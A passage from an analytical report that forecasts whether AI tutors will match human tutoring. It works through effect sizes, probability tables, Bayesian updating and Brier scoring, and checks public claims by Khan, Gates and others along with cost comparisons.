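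2. The average of three trials varies by 0.081 ÷ √3, or 0.047 SD. Its 90% interval therefore extends 1.645 × 0.047, or 0.077 SD, on each side. To keep that interval above zero, the estimate must exceed 0.077 SD, which is slightly stricter than the 0.075 minimum.
3. Our uncertainty about the average itself brings the total to √(0.047² + 0.04²), or 0.061 SD.
4. If the tools don't improve, the expected effect is 0.06 SD. The bar is (0.077 − 0.06) ÷ 0.061, or about 0.27 standard deviations, above that. A normal distribution puts 39% of its area beyond this point.

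Finally, we allow for better models and design. We use the earlier scenarios but lower the chance of a large improvement from 15% to 10%, because schools will have chosen the tools in some of these trials by 2027.

| Change in the tools | Probability | Expected effect (SD) | Chance of passing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse results | 10% | 0.03 | 22% | 2% |
| No real difference | 45% | 0.06 | 39% | 18% |
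| Modest improvement | 35% | 0.09 | 59% | 21% |
| Large improvement | 10% | 0.16 | 91% | 9% |

The contributions add up to 50%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Human benchmark of 0.05 SD | 71% |
| Human benchmark of 0.16 SD | 20% |
| Today's average effect is 0.03 SD | 33% |
| Today's average effect is 0.09 SD | 67% |
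| The tools don't change | 39% |
| Only two trials qualify | 41% |
| Six trials qualify | 50% |
| Spread between programmes of 0.12 SD | 31% |
| Panel uses a wider interval designed for small pools | About 30% |

The benchmark affects the forecast most, so the answer depends as much on what human tutoring achieves in large programmes as on how well AI tutors perform. More variation between programmes lowers the chance, because it widens the interval that has to stay above zero. The last row is a technical choice that is easy to miss, and the organizers should settle it before the question opens.

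Giving the benchmark a 25% chance of being 0.05, a 50% chance of being 0.10 and a 25% chance of being 0.16 produces a forecast of 48%. We round down to 45%, partly because the panel may choose the wider interval and partly because of the record of past trials. Tes' *RCTs in education 'uninformative' and 'expensive'* (2019) reports that only 23% of the trials run by a British education funder showed statistical significance, while our assumptions give a single large AI tutor trial about a 50% chance of a significant gain. Mathematics software has a better record than most programmes, and some of the British trials may have been less precise, but the gap suggests our forecast is more likely to be too high than too low.

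The 45% applies only if at least two trials qualify. We put the chance of that at 75%. Research on AI in schools is growing quickly, but many trials are too short or too small, or rely on people to check the messages. The chance that the panel declares a Yes by the end of 2030 is therefore 0.75 × 0.45, or about 34%.

### Errors that would change the answer

Some common mistakes would have moved the 50% a long way:

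- **Using the best trial as the average.** Sierra Leone's result is about 0.13 SD even after halving it to allow for the test. Starting from that figure would raise the chance of passing to 85%, but it is one of the best results so far.
- **Counting one study twice.** The Sierra Leone trial is already in the pool of short experiments, so a separate row for it would give it extra weight. Likewise, Khan's essay, Barshay's article and the Tennessee paper are three accounts of one trial.
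- **Treating a narrow test as a broad one.** If we had used the short experiments' average of 0.19 SD as the effect on a state test, the forecast would have been 97%.

### How the wording changes the answer

Question C uses the average of all qualifying trials. The benchmark would be far easier to reach if one passing trial were enough. Suppose true effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.10 SD with a spread of 0.10 SD, and the benchmark is 0.16 SD. One trial chosen in advance has a 27% chance of passing. With five independent trials, the chance that all fail is 0.73⁵, or about 20%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 80%.

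Real trials also measure their effects with error, which makes high results more common:

| Standard error of each trial (SD) | One trial named in advance | At least one of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true effects) | 27% | 80% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 83% | 12% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 87% | 17% |

The forecast for the same AI tutors would therefore be 12% or 83%, depending on one phrase in the question. It also depends on how independent the trials are. If half the variation in true effects were common to all five trials, for example because they tested similar products, the 80% would fall to about 60%.

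Luck will usually also have inflated the result of the trial that passes. With a standard error of 0.10, the best of five results would average about 0.26 SD, but the true effect behind it would average only 0.18. Duckworth and colleagues corrected for this problem, known as the winner's curse. Their best set of emails appeared to raise the number of lessons by 5.06%, and the correction reduced that to 3.30%. They could not rule out that one of several other sets was actually the best.

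### Shorter forecasts for questions A, B and D

**Question A** compares one hour of AI tutoring with one hour of human tutoring. AI tutors slightly outperformed human tutors in *StudentBench*'s quantitative section, but the students were paid adults, and the new Cambridge study was less favourable to AI tutors. We assume that human tutors add 0.3 SD and that the trials have 200 students in each group and adjust for starting scores.

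| AI tutor's true share of the human gain | Our probability | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 88% |
| 85% | 30% | 68% |
| 60% | 20% | 24% |

This gives 69%, or about 70%. Such a trial is cheap, so we put the chance that one qualifies by 2030 at 85%.

**Question B** is harder for AI tutors because students have to keep working for at least ten hours and then remember the material three months later. We assume that human tutors' students are still 0.2 SD ahead at the delayed test and that each group has 300 students. If the AI tutor matches the human, it passes about 80% of the time. If it produces three quarters of the human gain, it passes just under half the time, and if it produces 40%, less than a tenth of the time. We give these three cases probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, so the forecast is about 40%. We would lower it if the trials left students to open the tutor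 at home. Trials for Question B are awkward to run because they need a year of human tutors and a delayed test, and we give only a 35% chance that one qualifies.

**Question D** needs a single estimate of at least 2 SD on a broad test. If effects average 0.10 SD with a spread of 0.20, 2 SD would be above the average by more than nine times the spread, so a true effect that large is close to impossible. A Yes is more likely to come from chance. D accepts estimates of the effect on students who used the tutor, and if only 4% of those offered it did so, researchers would divide the effect of the offer by 0.04. A chance difference of 0.08 SD would then become 2 SD, with a standard error of about 1 SD. Careful researchers would not publish that as a finding, but someone might. We put the probability of Yes at 0.5%.

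| Question | Chance of Yes if enough trials qualify | Chance that enough trials qualify | Overall chance of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one hour | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| B: months later | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| C: a school year, at scale | 45% | 75% | 34% |
| D: two-sigma claim | 0.5% | Not required | 0.5% |

### Updating when a new trial appears

Suppose a large new trial of an AI tutor reports 0.20 SD with a standard error of 0.05. Allowing for better tools, our estimate of the average effect before the trial was about 0.08 SD, with an uncertainty of 0.05. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the trial's result:

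weight on the trial = 0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.07² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.25

new average = 0.08 + 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.11 SD

In the denominator, the first 0.05² is our earlier uncertainty, 0.07² is the spread between programmes, and the last 0.05² is the trial's sampling error. If we left out the spread, we would be assuming that every school would get the same result as this one, and the weight would double, raising the average to 0.14 SD.

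The estimate for the trial's own programme moves much further, to about 0.17 SD, because most of the evidence about that programme comes from the trial itself. *The BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates) Framework for Interpreting Findings from Impact Evaluations* (Deke, Finucane and Thal, 2022) explains to education researchers how to do this kind of calculation, including how to choose prior evidence and check how much that choice matters. Mathematica's *Moving Beyond Statistical Significance* recommends reporting the probability that a programme has a meaningful effect. Here, the programme's true effect has about a 95% chance of being above 0.10 SD, but only a 59% chance of being above 0.16 SD.

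With a benchmark of 0.10 SD, the chance of a Yes on question C would rise from about 50% to 90% if the trial were one of the three that counted. If the trial didn't qualify, perhaps because people approved the messages, it would only be evidence about the trials that did, and the chance would rise to about 70%.

### What early usage data can predict

A forecaster may be able to get useful information in less than a year. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* (2025) describes research that used logs from a reading game in Uganda and two mathematics programs in the United States. From two to five hours of logged activity, the researchers could identify the students likely to finish in the top or bottom fifth on an outside test months later. They could do this about as well with the logs as with a test taken beforehand, though they couldn't predict exact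 scores.

That helps a teacher find students who are struggling, but it provides very little evidence about question C. A student who solves most problems at the first attempt in September will probably do well in June whether or not the software teaches her anything. A forecaster needs a comparison group to predict a programme's effect.

Forecasters can still use early logs to check whether students are on course to practise enough. If students offered a tutor average 12 minutes a week in the autumn and keep up that pace over 36 weeks, they will finish with 7.2 hours. At Tennessee's 0.0072 SD per hour, the effect would be about 0.05 SD, below C's minimum of 0.075. Another product may have a quite different rate per hour.

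### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Our 45% for C will score (0.45 − 1)², or 0.30, if the answer is Yes, and 0.20 if it is No. Nobody should score the forecast if the panel annuls the question. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes 45% can expect a score of about 0.25 by reporting 45%, and 0.37 by reporting 80%.

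Four questions are too few to separate skill from luck, and every forecaster will probably score almost zero on question D. Forecasting the effect size in every registered trial would give a better record. People can make such forecasts before the results are known on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which has collected more than 76,000 predictions about 150 studies.

Those forecasts should include a range. For the next large, year-long trial of an AI tutor, our 80% range for the measured effect on a broad test is about −0.05 to 0.20 SD. If we are judging our uncertainty well, about eight in ten such ranges should contain the result. Vivalt applied this check to six AI models. For five of them, 75% to 83% of results fell inside the 80% range; for the oldest, GPT-5.1, 65% did. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain only half the results should widen them before making the next forecast.

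## Checking public projections

Public predictions about AI tutors seldom include an effect size or a date, so nobody can score them as they stand. A forecaster can usually turn one into a testable claim in four steps:

1. Find the exact words, in a transcript or recording if there is one.
2. Work out what they imply: how large an effect, for which students and by when.
3. Compare that with the human benchmarks and the trials of AI tutors.
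4. Name the assumption that would change the answer most if it were wrong.

### Sal Khan in 2023 and 2026

In a 2023 TED talk, Khan said AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by giving every student on the planet a personal tutor. He presented Bloom's 2 SD as the effect of one-to-one tutoring and said such tutoring could make an average student exceptional. He was more cautious about whether AI could achieve that effect, saying that "we together have a chance of addressing the 2 sigma problem", according to a transcript from The Singju Post. He gave no date for this and no effect size for Khanmigo.

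Retellings were less cautious. The summary below the transcript says AI tutoring has the potential for outcomes similar to Bloom's. Khan Academy's *Sal Khan's 2023 TED Talk* repeats the gain of 2 standard deviations without qualification and does not mention the quizzes and retests that came with the tutoring.

If Khan meant that AI tutors would add 2 SD, his prediction matches question D, which has about a 0.5% chance of a Yes. If he meant that they would help students in schools as much as human tutors do, it is closer to question C, which has about a 45% chance of a Yes if enough trials qualify. The most important assumption is that a human tutor adds 2 SD. But an AI tutor that perfectly copied the human tutors in large programmes would add about 0.10 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

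Three years later, Khan told Matt Barnum of the education news site Chalkbeat, "For a lot of students, it was a non-event." His next sentence was "They just didn't use it much." Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase "a lot of students" as "most students", which is slightly stronger. Khan's remark was about use, and the Tennessee data support it, but a forecaster can infer little from it about how much students learn when they do use the tutor. In his later reply, Khan says that for students who engaged, Khanmigo "did what we designed it to do", which describes how the software behaved. He gives no test results for those students.

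Khan now calls AI "part of the solution" and thinks Khan Academy can have the most effect by "investing in the human systems". Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said in the same interview that she did not yet see a revolution in education. Neither statement disproves the 2023 prediction, which had no date and could still come true.

### Bill Gates from 2023 to 2026

Gates spoke about AI tutors at an education technology conference in April 2023. According to GeekWire's quotes, he thought the software was already impressive at reading and writing, and expected the same "within the next 18 months for math as well". NDTV's *Bill Gates Says AI Chatbots Will Teach Children To Read, Write* (2023) instead reported that chatbots would help children with reading and writing in 18 months.

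That gave Gates until about October 2024. The prediction was reasonable as a claim about what software could do. Khan, who saw an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, now says the models are far better at mathematics than they were then. But Gates set no deadline for students to learn more from them. He said AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could", which is a higher bar than question C because it means matching the best human tutors rather than the average large programme. He also warned investors to expect many dead ends.

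In 2025 Gates predicted that great tutoring would become free and commonplace "over the next decade", or by about 2035 (Fortune, 2025). This is mainly a prediction about price and supply, and at $10 to $15 per student a year the price is already close to free. The weak point is that students who have a tutor may not use it, as the low use of Khanmigo in Tennessee showed.

By August 2026 Gates sounded more worried. Walsh (2026), in *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education*, reports his view that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented" or the worst cause of unfairness. Results so far fall between these extremes, so they don't count for or against his view. A forecaster could instead ask whether AI tutors help weak students more than strong ones. The early evidence is not encouraging, since stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone.

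### Companies and schools that credit AI

Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* describes the Sierra Leone result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, a conversion that depends on how little students there normally gain in a year. It also states that students who used the tutor as much as recommended gained 0.38 SD, enough to move an average student into the top third of the class. That gain would move the student to the 65th percentile, just short of the top third. The effect of being offered the tutor, 0.258 SD, would move the same student to the 60th percentile, with a margin of error from the 51st to the 69th.

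John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute makes a similar claim in *AI Tutors*, his debate with Warner about Khan's 2024 book. He credits Rori, the WhatsApp tutor in Ghana, with an extra year of learning for $5 a student. If Rori's effect was really 0.12 to 0.24 standard deviations of ordinary scores, it equals 0.6 to 1.6 years of learning at the World Bank's rates for poorer countries, or 0.3 to 0.6 years at the rough American rate. Bailey's list of seven supporting studies also appears to include the Harvard physics experiment twice, under different descriptions.

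Schools' claims are harder to check because they often lack a comparison group. Google reports on a network of Don Bosco schools in northern Italy, with 700 educators and 9,000 students, where teachers used Gemini to prepare materials. The teachers found that 80% to 99% of students in each class mastered the skills planned for the lesson. But the teachers chose the skills and judged the results themselves, and Google doesn't give the share of students who mastered them before teachers used Gemini, so 80% could be an improvement, a decline or no change.

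Khan also points to Newark, New Jersey, where students using Khan Academy made gains on state mathematics tests. Students usually improve over a year, so the useful number is how much more these students gained than similar students who didn't use Khan Academy.

Selection may also explain some of the high scores that private schools credit to AI, because the schools choose their students or the students' parents choose the schools. Suppose such a school reports that its average student scores at the 90th percentile, or 1.28 SD above the national average. If the same students were at the 84th percentile when they enrolled, they were already 1 SD above average, and at most 0.28 SD of the lead arose at the school. Smaller classes, motivated classmates and private tutors could explain some of that 0.28 SD.

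A school's average score can also rise because weaker students leave. If the weakest fifth withdraw, the average rises by about 0.35 of the school's own standard deviation, even if nobody learns anything. That is as large as the effect of a good human tutoring programme. A forecaster should therefore ask for the results of everyone who enrolled, including those who left.

A claim that students "learn twice as fast" can be checked the same way. A typical American seventh grader gains about 0.30 SD in mathematics in a year, so learning twice as fast would mean gaining an extra 0.30 SD a year. A fair comparison would use students elsewhere who had the same starting scores and similar families. If a school has more applicants than places, it could admit students by lottery and also test the applicants who are not admitted. Even then, the difference in scores would reflect the effect of the whole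 school. Measuring the AI's share would require a second group of students at the same school who did not use it.

### The argument from cost

The optimists' best argument is that AI tutors are cheap enough to be worth buying even if they don't match human tutors. The table compares the Tennessee programme with Saga's tutoring in Chicago. The middle column adds a hypothetical staff cost for a school that would have to pay someone $50 an hour to lead groups of six through 75 to 120 hours of sessions.

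| | Tennessee, licence only | Tennessee, with staff | Saga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per student a year | $15 | $640 to $1,015 | $3,500 to $4,300 |
| Effect (SD) | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| Cost per 0.1 SD | $19 to $25 | $800 to $1,690 | $875 to $2,390 |

On the licence alone, the software costs between 35 and 127 times less for the same total gain. (Saga's effects are for students who took part. Using the equivalent Tennessee figures, 0.09 to 0.14 SD, would make the software look better still.)

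Most of the advantage disappears when staff costs are included. The licence cost alone is the right figure for a district that already pays for the sessions, as the one in Tennessee did. A school with no such sessions would face a cost closer to the one in the middle column. Its students might also gain more than 0.08 SD, because their sessions would not replace other remedial teaching, as the Tennessee programme did. The Tennessee district also had help from a research team, and Oreopoulos and Low caution that other schools may not get the same support.

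The ratio also makes a gain of 0.07 SD for each of four students equal to a gain of 0.28 SD for one. That may be fine for a district that wants to raise its average, but a student who is half a standard deviation behind and needs to pass algebra this year can't get the larger gain by using four licences at once.

She could use the software for four years, but the gains might not accumulate from year to year, since returning students in Tennessee gained less than new ones. Students who had the programme only in its first year were 0.058 SD ahead in the second year, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.18, so they may have kept all of their gain or none of it.

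Oreopoulos and Low warn against using their result to argue for replacing tutors, because human tutoring produces more learning per student. A small gain for $15 per student is still excellent value for a district that already runs remedial sessions.

### StudentBench's ratio of 918

Northcutt and colleagues report that the cheapest AI tutor they tested, Gemma 4 31B, matched human tutors at 918 times lower cost. They divided the cost of a session by the average gain in percentage points:

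AI tutor: $0.0667 ÷ 12.74 points = $0.0052 per point

human tutor: $75 ÷ 15.61 points = $4.81 per point

Students who had no tutor also gained 7.8 points, so neither tutor produced the whole gain. The two costs also cover different things, because the $75 is a price that one tutoring company advertised in 2018 and has to cover the firm's overheads, while the 7 cents pays only for computing. The table corrects for the gain students made without a tutor, then adds a modest cost for supervision, assuming that an adult paid $50 an hour keeps ten students working.

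| Calculation | Human cost ÷ AI cost, per point gained |
|---|---|
| As published | 918 |
| Counting only gains beyond the no-tutor group | About 840 |
| The same, with $5 of supervision per AI session | About 11 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro instead of Gemma, without supervision | About 4 |

Very large cost ratios are unreliable because the smaller cost is close to zero, so leaving out almost any expense changes the ratio substantially. The participants in *StudentBench* did not need a supervisor, but each was paid $50 to take part. An AI tutor that is 11 times cheaper would still be very good value, provided its students kept learning as well over a year as they did in that hour.

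### Projections for whole countries

A claim that AI tutors will make a country richer multiplies several numbers together:

rise in earnings = effect × share of students reached × persistence × economic return

Persistence is the share of the gain that lasts, and the economic return is the percentage rise in earnings for each SD increase in test scores. The example below uses an invented return of 10% to keep the arithmetic simple.

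| | Two-sigma version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the offer | 2 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Share of students offered the tutor | 100% | 50% |
| Share of the gain that lasts | 100% | 50% |
| Rise in earnings per SD | 10% | 10% |
| Average rise in earnings | 20% | 0.18% |

The first answer is more than 100 times the second, although both use the same economic return. Most of the difference comes from the effect size, so a projection that starts from Bloom's figure will be far too high even if the rest of the analysis is careful.

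The gain would also arrive slowly. If school leavers replace about one fortieth of the workforce each year, then ten years after the first tutored students start work, only a quarter of workers will have had an AI tutor. In the cautious version, average earnings would be about 0.04% higher by then.

Anyone replacing the 10% with a published estimate should check how the researchers obtained it. If they compared adults who had scored well at school with adults who had scored badly, some of the difference in pay comes from family background and other advantages. If they followed children whose scores had risen because of a programme, the estimate already includes any fading of those gains, so multiplying by persistence would count it twice. Part of the return may also come from beating other applicants to a job, and that part disappears if everyone's scores rise. The second factor should be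 the share of students offered the tutor, because multiplying by the share who used it would count low use twice.

The software can be a good investment even if the national gains are small. On the cautious assumptions, a student offered the tutor would earn 0.35% more, or $175 a year on a salary of $50,000. Even if the return were one twentieth as large, she would earn about $9 more every year for a one-time payment of $15. The weakest assumption is the 0.07 SD effect, because the average effect of today's AI tutors could still be close to zero.

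### Claims that AI tutors fail or do harm

The same four steps apply to pessimistic claims. In Second Breakfast's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, the education technology historian Audrey Watters writes that there has been no AI revolution in education. If a revolution means effects as large as Bloom's, the trials support her claim. But some readers will take "no revolution" to mean "no effect", which is a different claim.

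The claim that "AI tutoring does nothing" is probably wrong in general, but it will be true in some schools. The estimates behind question C put the average effect of today's AI tutors at 0.06 SD, with a standard error of 0.04, which leaves about a 7% chance that the true average is zero or negative. For a single new programme, the chance of a zero or negative effect is higher, about 23%, because programmes differ.

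The claim is stronger if it refers only to the conversation. Among Tennessee students with similar starting scores, each extra skill mastered per week was associated with scores 0.015 SD higher. Extra chats with Khanmigo were not associated with higher scores after controlling for the number of skills mastered. Struggling students may chat more, which would hide a benefit, so this is only weak evidence that the chats didn't help.

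In the debate over Khan's book, the writer John Warner bases his scepticism on history. Sidney Pressey built an "Automatic Teacher" in the 1920s, B. F. Skinner tried again in the 1950s, and IBM abandoned a five-year effort in 2017. This history is a good reason to doubt predictions of a revolution, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect because a list of failures leaves out programs such as ASSISTments, which raised scores by 0.18 SD in Maine. Bailey replies that a language model supplies expertise, while earlier technology supplied only information. The trials haven't yet shown that language models raise scores more than the older software did.

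In April 2026, responding to Khan's remarks about one product, Meyer claimed that the dream of software tutoring as well as humans had died. His claim amounts to a forecast of No on questions A, B and C. *StudentBench* came out five months later, and we put the chance of a Yes on question A at about 70% if a suitable trial takes place. For B and C, a No is only slightly more likely than a Yes.

Gates himself warns that AI "could also lead to many people learning less". Walsh reports that Gates cited a 2025 study linking heavier AI use with less critical thinking, especially among younger people, but that link doesn't show which came first. The Turkish experiment provides better evidence. Students in it who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam. Together with the gains in other experiments, this result shows that AI can either harm or help learning.

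The projection about "many people" could still be right even if the average student benefits. Based on the pooled short experiments, a new experiment would have about a 15% chance of a negative true effect. If classrooms varied as much as those experiments, about 1.5 million of a country's 10 million students would learn less with AI while the national average rose. The share could be higher where students mostly use ordinary chatbots for homework. Gates favours tools that explain a new idea fully and later withhold the answer when checking whether the student has understood it.
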